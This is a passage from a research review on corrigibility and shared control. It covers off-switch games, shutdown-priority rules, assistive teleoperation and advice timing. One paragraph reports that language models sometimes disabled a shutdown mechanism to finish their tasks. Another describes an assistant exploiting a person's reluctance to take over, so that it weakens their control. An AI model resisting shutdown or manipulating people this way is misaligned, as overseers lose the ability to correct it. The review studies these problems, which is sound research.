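Later work on the off-switch problem tries to make the person and the learning more realistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object to Wängberg and colleagues' version because it treats an irrational person as someone who sometimes tries to get the worst outcome. In their version, the person finds it hard to tell similar options apart and chooses between them almost at random. The person first tells the robot which options they prefer, for example which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot estimates their tastes from these answers and then proposes something new. It can go ahead with the proposal, leave things as they are, or defer to the person.

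| | Robot is certain about the person's tastes | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person who sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the numbers |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for a robot to defer to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient. A robot that is certain won't defer to such a person, even if the robot is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three others, which tracked their uncertainty with methods of varying accuracy, sometimes deferred and made similar decisions to one another.

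Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build such robots on models that give only a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do. That follows if the robot always maximises expected reward, but a designer could instead program it to ask before certain actions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) takes a related approach, studying when to use limited human oversight without having the robot infer what the person wants. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the robot's starting beliefs are correct, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

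The model accounts for the effort of asking. If asking subtracts 0.1 points in the earlier off-switch example, deferring is worth 0.5 − e instead of 0.6 − e, so it is the better choice only if the person errs less than 30% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing from asking, so even a tiny penalty will stop it from deferring to a perfectly rational person.

### Choices between options that people can't compare

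Some choices look like errors only because the person had to choose between options they could not rank. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a customer-service worker decides whether to refund a customer at once or ask for the product back first. Suppose the worker cares about both the company's money and the customer's satisfaction. An immediate refund scores 2 for money and 8 for satisfaction, while asking for the product back scores 8 for money and 2 for satisfaction. The worker may not have settled how much of one to give up for the other. If the software requires an answer, the worker might choose the immediate refund on Monday and ask for the product back on Tuesday.

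Neither choice is a mistake, but a robot that assumes one fixed reward function will treat the change as a sign that the worker is unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a robot, if it has no uncertainty, will never defer to the worker, even though the worker is rational. They note that companies usually force choices in this way when they collect preference data for training language models.

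The remedy is to let people say that they can't compare the options. The robot then learns two reward functions, one for money and one for satisfaction, and no longer counts the worker's changes of mind as errors. No alternative to deferring is then clearly better. This guarantee is weaker than the original, under which deferring to a rational person was always at least as good as any alternative. When one option pays more and the other is more satisfying, the theory doesn't determine which the robot should choose.

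### Putting shutdown orders first

In the same paper, Benavoli and colleagues also propose that the robot rank its options by whether they comply with a shutdown order, and use the value of its tasks only to break ties. A finite bonus for obeying could always turn out to be too small. If obeying is worth 100 points and each task the robot could finish is worth 30, four tasks outweigh it. An infinite bonus would give every obedient plan the same infinite value, so the robot couldn't choose between them.

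Under this rule, the robot doesn't consider whether a shutdown order might be mistaken. Benavoli and colleagues justify this by assuming that a shutdown order is simple enough for even a fallible person to get right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also keeps safety separate from the task. It argues that a small set of separate reward functions is enough to make a robot accept correction in a version of the off-switch game with private information. Both proposals partly provide what Carey asked for, since compliance no longer depends on the robot correctly modelling what the person wants.

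Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that how to build such a ranking into a real system is still an open question. They cite an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Telling a model which instruction takes priority is evidently not enough to make it comply, since most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's message.

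A strict ranking also means that the car would stop for the toddler. Benavoli and colleagues would address this by making it safe to stop, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead requires machines to comply with shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, because the desirable response may vary from case to case. This would let the designer exclude the toddler's orders, but the car would then have to recognise who was giving an order, and it could get that wrong too.

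## When to take over control

A robot can either follow a single order such as "stop" or not, but a joystick sends a stream of small commands, and a machine can change any of them before the robot's arm moves. The machine has to determine many times a second whether its estimate of the person's goal is good enough to improve on what they are doing.

### A threshold for acting

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out the basic rule: a machine should act when acting has a higher expected value than holding back. Four outcomes matter, because the machine can act or hold back, and the person may or may not have the goal in question. Once each outcome has a value, the rule becomes a threshold on the probability of the goal:

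threshold = loss from acting on a wrong goal / (that loss + gain from acting on the right goal)

The loss and the gain are both measured relative to waiting. In the joystick example, suppose finishing the right reach is worth 1 point, finishing the wrong one is worth −4, and waiting is worth 0. The threshold is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. At β = 1, a single push to the left raises the machine's belief that the person wants the cup to 0.88, so the machine takes over. At β = 0.25, the same push raises it only to 0.62, and the machine takes over only after three pushes in a row.

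If the person's β is 0.25 but the machine assumes it is 1, the machine will take over after one push and calculate an average gain of 0.40 points. It will infer the right goal only 62% of the time, so it will lose 0.89 points on average. Overestimating someone's rationality therefore makes a machine take over too early, which is one reason to estimate β during the task.

Waiting is worth 0 points here, but its real value depends on what the person would do alone. If they would continue the reach themselves, the machine should take over only if it is more likely to be right than they are to succeed, as in the off-switch game. A machine that is 88% sure should leave someone alone if they succeed 95% of the time. If they succeed only 60% of the time, it can take over after one push even at β = 0.25. A clumsy person's goal is harder to infer, but the machine also risks less by replacing their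 commands.

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, describes systems that take more control when the user is slow or gives erratic commands, and hand it back when the user is doing well. But erratic commands are also weak evidence of the user's goal, so a system that responds only to performance may take control when its estimate of that goal is least reliable.

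Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that read a person's email and could open their calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the person wanted the calendar, so it didn't need a theory of how rational people are. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The threshold could change with the situation. It rises when someone is deep in another task, because an unwanted window is more annoying then, and falls when they are in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come.

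LookOut could also ask the user. If the stakes are those of the joystick example and asking loses 0.2 points, it should do nothing below a probability of 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.95, and act without asking above 0.95. The option to ask thus raises the threshold for acting without asking from 0.8 to 0.95, if people answer correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. A robot arm can also give partial help by adjusting a movement instead of taking it over.

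### Blending the two commands

The simplest way to adjust a movement is to take a weighted average of the person's command and the machine's, with weight w on the machine's. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) show that many older systems are special cases of this. For example, a robot that takes over the last few centimetres of a grasp switches w from 0 to 1 near the target. They propose that w should depend on the machine's confidence in its prediction of the goal.

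To predict the goal, they assume that people noisily minimise some quantity, such as the length of the path. The machine then compares detours:

detour for a goal = path so far + shortest path from here to the goal − shortest path from the start to the goal

Suppose a person's hand starts 8 cm from a cup and 13 cm from a bottle. After moving 6 cm, it is 5 cm from the cup and 7 cm from the bottle. The person has taken a 3 cm detour if they want the cup and no detour if they want the bottle. If each centimetre of detour loses 1 point and β = 1, the machine gives the bottle a probability of 95%, although the cup is closer.

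Their simplest measure of confidence uses only the distance to the predicted goal:

confidence = 1 − distance to the goal / cut-off distance (or 0 beyond the cut-off)

This doesn't account for how well the person steers. If they drift towards the wrong object, the machine helps more as they approach it, which pulls the arm even closer.

Averaging can also stop the arm when the two commands cancel out. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always get it moving again with a different push, except in contrived cases. The proof doesn't rule out the collisions that averaging can cause.

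Earlier studies disagreed about how strongly a machine should intervene at a given level of confidence. In one, people preferred a fully autonomous mode for a complicated planning task, while in another they preferred manual control for grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people control a robot arm with their own arm movements, and compared timid assistance with aggressive assistance, which took over more readily. People preferred aggressive assistance on hard tasks but were split on easy ones, which would explain the earlier disagreement. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), a longer version of the work, concludes that how strongly the robot intervenes should also depend on its confidence in the user. Another approach is to let users decide. In Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project, people with and without spinal cord injuries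 described aloud how they wanted the robot to share control, and the researchers adjusted it accordingly.

### Helping with every goal at once

Blending supports one predicted goal at a time. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) instead weight a movement's value under each goal by that goal's probability, a method they call hindsight optimization. They add a penalty equal to the squared difference between the robot's command and the person's, which keeps the robot close to what the person is doing.

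When two objects lie on opposite sides of the hand, their pulls partly cancel, so the strength of the help is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. After one push to the left, the machine pulls left at 76% of full strength with an assumed β of 1, and at 24% with an assumed β of 0.25. If the person's β is really 0.25, assuming 1 makes the pull about three times too strong. This is a milder error than a full takeover because the person can still push back.

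Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer in a noisily optimal way and ignore the help they are getting. They need this assumption only to infer the goal. To score the robot's movements, they assume that the robot will finish the task alone, so a wrong model of the person doesn't affect this part of the calculation. But the robot also can't prepare for mistakes the person may make later.

Ten people with experience in robotics used hindsight optimization and blending to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimization, they finished faster and used the joysticks less, and they noticed that they were faster. But their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization). With so few people, the difference from a neutral 4 was not statistically significant. One participant who had become faster with hindsight optimization said, "I still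 don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In the later feeding task, people preferred a method of this kind to one that waits for a clear prediction, so preference may depend on the task and on the alternative method.

The assumption that people ignore the help was wrong for some participants, who let the robot do most of the work and pushed only to correct it. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) reports similar behavior in drone pilots, who turned the drone until the camera faced the target and then left the flying to the assistant. When someone relies on the machine like this, a push to the left may only mean that the arm has drifted too far right. A machine that interprets every push as if the person were steering alone will count it as evidence that the person wants the cup.

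### Overriding only what is wrong for every goal

Some actions are mistakes whatever the person's goal, such as steering a car off the road. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) bases a rule on this idea, called Interventional Diffusion Assistance.

The method has three parts:

1. A program learns to do the task expertly by trial and error, with the goal visible. This gives an estimate of the action value of any command under any goal, assuming expert play afterwards.
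2. A second program, the copilot, learns from 10 million of the expert's recorded actions, with all information about the goal removed. It adds random noise to the person's command and then removes noise in a way it has learned from the expert, which moves the command towards something an expert might do.
3. At each moment, the machine compares the person's command with the copilot's under every possible goal. It uses the copilot's command only if that command is better under all of them.

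As a formula, the comparison is

score = share of goals for which the copilot's command is better − share for which it is worse

and the machine overrides the person only if the score is 1. The rule has no threshold or weight to tune. Nor does it need the probability of each goal, so no value of β enters the decision to override.

*To the Noise and Back* (2023) introduced the copilot and applied it to every command. In that paper's tests, people succeeded more often with the copilot than without help in two simulated spacecraft tasks, and rated it higher. McMahan and colleagues tested whether it would do better if it intervened only when needed. Eight people new to the game Lunar Lander each played 90 rounds alone, 90 with constant assistance and 90 with the override rule, without knowing which was which.

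| Result | Alone | Constant assistance | Override rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the pad | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Crashed or left the screen | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |

Participants found the game easier with the override rule than with constant assistance, and felt more in control. They also thought their inputs had more effect, about as much as when they played alone. Most overrides happened at the start, when the game gives the craft a random push, and just before touchdown.

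Constant assistance still led to fewer than half as many crashes. If missing the pad or running out of time scores 0, constant assistance scores higher on average when a crash loses more than about five times as many points as a landing gains. A crash in a real aircraft would surely be that much worse than a landing is good, so the best rule for a game may not be the best for a vehicle.

### The limits of requiring agreement

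This rule suits Lunar Lander, because tipping over is bad wherever the pad is, but it does not suit the joystick example. There, pushing right is worse than pushing left for someone who wants the cup and better for someone who wants the bottle, so the machine would never override either push. Suppose the person pushes left twice and then right by mistake. At β = 1, the belief in the cup is 0.88, so a machine with a threshold of 0.8 would correct the slip, but a machine using the override rule would not.

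McMahan and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had to touch targets anywhere within its reach. A simulated user who often moved at random hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with the override rule, while an expert hit 18.8. For a user who tended to repeat the previous command, the rate barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.7. With constant assistance, none of these users hit any targets, probably because the copilot couldn't infer exactly where the target was. When goals can be anywhere, the override rule usually helps little, but it also does little harm.

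If the machine may take over only when doing so gives a better result for every possible goal, a single unlikely goal can prevent it from intervening. For example, it won't step in if the person's command would wreck the craft under 999 of 1,000 possible goals but is slightly better than the machine's under the last one. McMahan and colleagues suggest removing unlikely goals from the comparison. This would allow more corrections, but the machine would have to judge from the person's behaviour which goals are unlikely. It would then need the human model again, with the risk of getting β wrong.

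The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the paper says. McMahan and colleagues show that the rule won't harm a nearly optimal person, and argue that a very poor one will do at least as well as the copilot would alone. In the second argument, they mistakenly treat a command that isn't better for every goal as if it were better for none. Suppose someone wants the cup but always pushes right, and the copilot would push left. The copilot alone would reach the cup, but the override rule lets the person keep pushing right, because pushing left would be worse for someone who wanted the bottle, and so the arm goes to the bottle.

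Another problem is that the action values assume expert play after the current command. Suppose an expert lands 99% of the time after a fast descent and 97% after a slow one, while a beginner lands 30% of the time after a fast descent and 70% after a slow one. If this holds for every landing site, the machine will replace a beginner's slow descent with a fast one. The machine can step in again later, which reduces the problem, and the results with real beginners show no sign of it. But the risk is greater in tasks where the machine can correct only a few actions.

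Someone also has to supply the expert. McMahan and colleagues trained theirs in a simulator, and had to start it from many different positions because its estimates were poor in situations it hadn't seen. Fu and colleagues argue more broadly that copilots that correct individual commands without inferring the task can improve how a person carries out each movement, but don't plan across several steps and may struggle with tasks outside their training data.

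### Preserving the person's options

A machine can also help without an expert or a list of goals, by making it easier for the person to reach whatever they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, base this on empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment = the most information that a person's actions can carry about the resulting state

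Suppose a person pushes a joystick to choose which of two objects a robot arm reaches. If the arm always goes the way they push, their empowerment is 1 bit. If it goes the wrong way 20% of the time, their empowerment falls to 0.28 bits. A machine that steadies the arm can restore their empowerment to 1 bit without knowing which object they want.

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks. With the person in the centre and a block on each side, the results were:

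| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither of them the true one | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then stopped next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck. An assistant that maximised empowerment avoided this, but the person took nearly twice as many steps as with an assistant that chose correctly between two goals. When the person started in a corner, goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time, so its disadvantage depends heavily on the situation.

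Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow for a live game, so in a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues approximated it by how widely the craft's position varied after random actions. Each participant played with two copilots, one of which earned a bonus for keeping this variation high. The bonus raised the success rate from 17% to 33%. The copilot slowed the craft and kept it stable, which made it easier to steer. The 33% isn't directly comparable to the 91.7% in McMahan and colleagues' study, because the controls differed and Du and colleagues had no expert to learn from.

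The main drawback is that reaching a goal usually means giving up other options. A craft that has landed can't go anywhere else. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the players and hovered. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant that only tried to preserve the family's options would work against them.

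That paper measures the influence of what the person tends to do, instead of everything they could do, and uses a method that scales to larger tasks. In a simulated kitchen where two cooks work in a cramped room, its assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred the person's reward function and 69 for one that moved at random. The cook it helped was a program trained to imitate people, and the paper reports no tests with real people. The assistant needs no human model, but the guarantee that it helps rests on a proof linking this measure to the person's reward, which assumes that people are noisily rational and that their goals are spread evenly over all possibilities.

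Empowerment also doesn't measure which options matter. Someone who can set eight lights to any pattern but can't steer the arm has 8 bits of empowerment, while someone who can only choose between the cup and the bottle has 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) proves a general version of this result for cases where the person can control more things than they have possible goals. A joystick that always moved the arm the wrong way would also give the person a full bit, even though they would get the wrong object until they learned to push the other way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that increasing one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's when several people share a space.

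Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the machine infers the goal when possible and otherwise preserves options. In their grid, this would have freed the person waiting beside a blocked square. Recent work has mostly tried to improve the inference instead. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains the goal estimate and the assistance together, because systems that keep them separate often adapt poorly when the goal is very uncertain. Fu and colleagues' robot arm uses a simpler fallback, handing back control when no goal fits.

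## When and what to suggest

A machine can also leave every action to the person and only make suggestions. This can still do harm, even though the person can ignore bad advice, because someone who follows only part of good advice can end up worse off than if they had received none.

### How good advice can do harm

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the example of a task with at most two steps. Going left at the start earns 0.5 points and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced person goes left at the start, and would pick a direction at random if they reached the second choice.

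Suppose an assistant suggests going right each time. The person follows each suggestion with probability α, the acceptance probability, and otherwise does what they would have done alone. It is easiest to work backwards:

- At the second choice, the person follows the advice with probability α and earns 1 point. Otherwise they choose at random and earn 0 on average. Reaching this choice is therefore worth α points.
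- At the start, the person follows the advice with probability α and reaches the second choice. Otherwise they go left and earn 0.5.

expected reward = α × α + (1 − α) × 0.5 = (1 − α)/2 + α²

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The advice helps only if α is above 0.5. Each suggestion is correct, but someone who takes the first and ignores the second ends up in a situation they would have avoided on their own and don't know how to handle.

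Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, prove that for any α between 0 and 1 and any number of points, there is a task in which suggesting the best actions does worse than staying silent by that many points. When decisions don't affect one another, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients, the best action is always the best advice, however often the doctor ignores it.

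### Planning for refusals

Dieckow and Murena's remedy is to have the assistant plan with the person's likely responses in mind. It treats each suggestion as a gamble:

P(next state | suggestion) = α × P(next state | suggested action) + (1 − α) × P(next state | person's own choice)

It then looks for the suggestions with the highest expected reward. At α = 0.3, the second choice is worth only 0.3 points, so the assistant suggests going left at the start and the person earns 0.5. Dieckow and Murena state that such an assistant never does worse on average than the person would alone, if it knows α and what the person would do without advice.

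Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove a similar guarantee and find that the best advice changes abruptly at certain thresholds of α. In one of their simulations, an assistant advises an operator who would otherwise never repair a machine on when to do so. The standard advice remains the best as long as the operator follows it at least 88% of the time. Below that, an assistant that doesn't account for refusals earns up to 13.34% less reward than one that adjusts its advice.

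They also describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. Researchers changed the recommendations that workers were more likely than not to overrule. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Some refusals had been sensible, because workers could see that an item would fold or compress into a smaller box, which the software could not detect. A low α can therefore mean that the advice leaves out something relevant.

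An assistant that doesn't know α can estimate it from the person's responses, but some responses provide no information about it. In the two-step task, a person who goes left after the assistant suggests left would have gone left anyway. Dieckow and Murena's assistant allows for this by estimating α together with the person's own habits. They tested it on simulated users crossing a grid, who were drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. When α was 0.3 or less, it did significantly better than an assistant that always suggested the best route, and about as well as one that knew the user's habits and α from the start. When users grew less willing to accept advice and the assistant could stay silent, it made suggestions only at critical moments.

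Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated α. Whether overestimating is the worse error probably depends on how bad a half-followed plan can be. In the two-step task, underestimating α is worse. An assistant that assumes α is 0.3 when it is 0.95 suggests left and loses 0.43 points, while one that assumes 0.95 when it is 0.3 suggests right and loses only 0.06. But if the wrong turn at the second choice lost 10 points instead of 1, overestimating α would lose 1 point and underestimating it only 0.21.

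### Suggestions that people can evaluate

So far α has been the same for every suggestion, but people find some suggestions more convincing than others. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, assume that a person first picks an action of their own and then considers switching to the assistant's:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of the suggestion − value of their own choice)))

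Both values are the person's own estimates. At β = 1, the person switches 88% of the time if the suggestion looks 2 points better than their own choice, and 12% of the time if it looks 2 points worse. Advice therefore has an advantage over taking control, because the person rejects many of the assistant's mistakes. In one simulation, managers who misjudged demand decided how much of each of three products to make. They earned 124 points alone and 186 with advice. An assistant that watched them for a while and then took over earned 166.

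The same filter blocks good advice when the person's view is biased. De Peuter and Kaski also simulated tourists planning a day trip, about half of whom refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that worked out which tourists had this bias did better than assistants that assumed all or none of them had it. All these simulated people chose according to the formula the assistant used to predict them, so the results don't show how the assistant would cope with people who choose differently.

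People may also turn down a good proposal because it is too hard to evaluate. A programmer might accept a small patch but reject a better rewrite of the whole program, because checking the rewrite would take too long. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by subtracting the burden of evaluating a proposal from what the person would gain by accepting it:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (gain − ρ × burden)))

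The burden grows with the distance between the proposal and what the person has now, and ρ measures how much the burden deters this person. A proposal is more likely to succeed than fail only if the gain is larger than ρ × burden.

Suppose that each step of change gains the person 1 point, the burden is the square of the number of steps, β is 1 and ρ is 0.5:

| Size of the proposed change | Chance of acceptance | Average gain |
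|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 62% | 0.62 |
| 2 steps | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 steps | 18% | 0.55 |
| 4 steps | 2% | 0.07 |

The person is most likely to accept a one-step change, but a two-step change gains more on average. An assistant that chose suggestions only for their chance of being accepted would therefore suggest changes that are too small.

### What a rejection can teach

An assistant usually doesn't know ρ, and the proposals that reveal most about it are ones the person will probably reject. Suppose the assistant thinks someone is equally likely to be patient (ρ = 0.25) or impatient (ρ = 0.75). A patient person accepts a one-step change 68% of the time and an impatient person 56%, so neither answer changes the assistant's belief much. For a three-step change, the figures are 68% and 2%. If the person accepts it, the assistant's belief that they are patient rises from 50% to 97%, and if they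 reject it, the belief falls to 25%. Overall, the person has a 65% chance of rejecting it.

Suggesting an even larger change is less useful. Patient people accept a six-step change only 5% of the time and impatient people almost never do, so a rejection is likely and leaves the belief that the person is patient at 49%.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under fairly broad conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is always more likely to be rejected than accepted. The answer is hardest to predict when acceptance and rejection are equally likely, but a slightly larger proposal makes the answer depend more on ρ.

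One assistant looks two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from the first response. In one task, it had five proposals to guide a simulated user along a corridor and down one of four branches. When proposals were hard to evaluate, it reached the user's preferred end point in 51.5% of attempts, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that considered only the next proposal. When proposals were easy to evaluate, looking ahead brought no benefit.

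In a shorter task with two possible goals, the assistant first proposed an intermediate step towards one of them and used the response to choose its next proposal. It succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for the short-sighted assistant. An assistant that also looked two proposals ahead but didn't expect to learn anything from the first response succeeded 55.5% of the time, so the benefit came from learning. However, the assistant was learning the user's goal, so this task doesn't directly test the result about ρ.

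Like Dieckow and Murena, Zhu and colleagues tested their assistant only with simulated users. In their tests, a rejection used up one of the assistant's few attempts but didn't make the user less willing to consider the next proposal. Real people may lose patience with an assistant that keeps making proposals it expects them to reject.

### Settling for a plan the person will allow

Sometimes the best plan is one that the person would interrupt. In Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski's *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022), a car takes a passenger to a vegan restaurant, and the passenger can take over at any time. The shortest route goes past a doughnut shop, where the passenger gives in to temptation, like the walker in Evans and colleagues' example. A detour avoids the shop but is two steps longer. The passenger takes over when

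value of their own choice − value of the car's choice > effort of taking over

with both values as the passenger sees them. In the simulations, passengers who could take over with very little effort always ended up with a doughnut. When taking over required moderate effort, they would still do it to stop at the shop, but not to avoid a detour of two steps. The car tried the shortest route first. After the passenger had taken over, it learned to use the detour, which greatly improved the result.

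These passengers wrongly assume that the car will agree with them from the next step onwards, so they consider each turn separately. Suppose taking over requires 0.25 points of effort and each turn the car proposes is 0.2 points worse than the passenger's own choice. The passenger will allow ten such turns without objecting and lose 2 points by their own standards. The car can use this to get someone past a doughnut shop, but the same tactic would work just as well if the car were wrong about what the passenger should eat. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person could exploit their biases to weaken their control.

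### Choosing when to speak

Experiments with real people suggest that estimating their willingness to comply is useful. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) had people steer a robot across a grid of ice, where both the person and the robot sometimes failed to spot slippery squares. The robot could stop or replace a move, and the person could insist on the original move. One version of the robot used each response to estimate how likely the person was to comply, and planned its interventions accordingly. The researchers analysed results from 25 of the 28 participants. These 25 scored significantly higher with this version than with one that followed a fixed rule, and 68% liked it best. This version also planned further ahead, so the estimate of compliance may account for only part of the improvement.

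In an earlier study with 30 other people, Natarajan and colleagues found that players scored highest when the robot took control, but most ranked that style of intervention last. They preferred a robot that stopped them and explained why, although the explanations didn't significantly improve their scores.

The largest of these experiments tested when to show advice and when to withhold it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. In the groups with advice, participants made their own estimate first and could revise it if they then saw a computer's. The score is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better:

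| When participants saw advice | Score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When a program predicted that it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The program had learned from earlier participants' estimates when the computer was likely to be more accurate than the person. It showed advice in 37% of cases, and people accepted this advice more than twice as often as people who saw advice every time. But showing advice at random produced most of the same increase, and the random group scored slightly lower than the group that always saw advice. People seem to take advice more seriously when they see less of it, but this helps only if the assistant chooses the right moments.

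The higher score also came with a different mix of mistakes. Participants helped by the program wrongly classed as risky 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms, compared with 38% for participants who always saw advice. But they missed more of the defendants who went on to break the terms (51% compared with 42%).

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The adviser withheld advice at random, so the advice it did give was no better than that of the adviser that always gave it. When some advice was withheld, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the rest, while people who didn't tended to accept less.

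Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Self-described experts have to weigh each recommendation against their own view, so they get a rest when the adviser is silent, while others lose help they were relying on. When the adviser always spoke, experts accepted less and less of its advice over time, even though all of it was sound. An assistant that treats α as a fixed trait would miss this decline and the fact that its own suggestions were causing it.

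Programmers often face the problem of timing, because coding assistants offer to complete what they are typing. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) varied how long an assistant waited before suggesting code. Developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions shown without a deliberate delay, 15.4% after a fixed pause, and 18.6% when the pause varied between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. The varying pause was shorter when developers had recently accepted more suggestions and longer when they were debugging. The share of suggestions they dismissed without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. Only nine developers used the assistant regularly, and they tried the three timings in the same order, so some of the increase in acceptance may come from practice. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) also finds that accepted suggestions usually follow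 longer gaps.

An assistant could also hide suggestions a programmer would probably reject. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used records from 535 programmers to show that a program could filter out a significant fraction of these in advance. But they also found that using acceptance as the reward for deciding what to show can lower the quality of the suggestions. One possible reason, based on the formula from *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, is that the change a person is most likely to accept may be too small to help them much.

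## Which mistakes justify overriding a person

An assistant that only makes suggestions leaves the decision to the person. A machine that can override them needs a reason to do so, and the obvious one is that they are about to make a mistake. The argument goes like this:

1. The person has a goal.
2. Their action serves it badly.
3. The machine knows of an action that would serve it better.
4. The machine should therefore replace the person's action with its own.

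The conclusion doesn't follow even if the first three steps are true, because a warning might work just as well, or the person might be entitled to choose badly. Philosophers discuss this problem as paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you believe it will benefit them. Someone who switches on a filter for their own hand tremor has consented, so the filter isn't paternalistic no matter how many of their movements it changes.

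### The man on the unsafe bridge

In the best-known example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe. Mill says that if there is no time to warn him, they may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, they should warn him and let him decide, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

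Taken literally, this rule would forbid almost every override by a machine that works with probabilities. A robot that is 95% sure the bridge will collapse knows only that there is a danger. Horvitz's rule of acting whenever the expected value is higher would have the robot seize the man, because a fall is so much worse than a detour. The two rules differ on what the robot needs to know before it acts. It may well know more than the man about the bridge, but he knows more about why he is crossing, so the third step of the argument can fail for his motives even when it holds for the facts.

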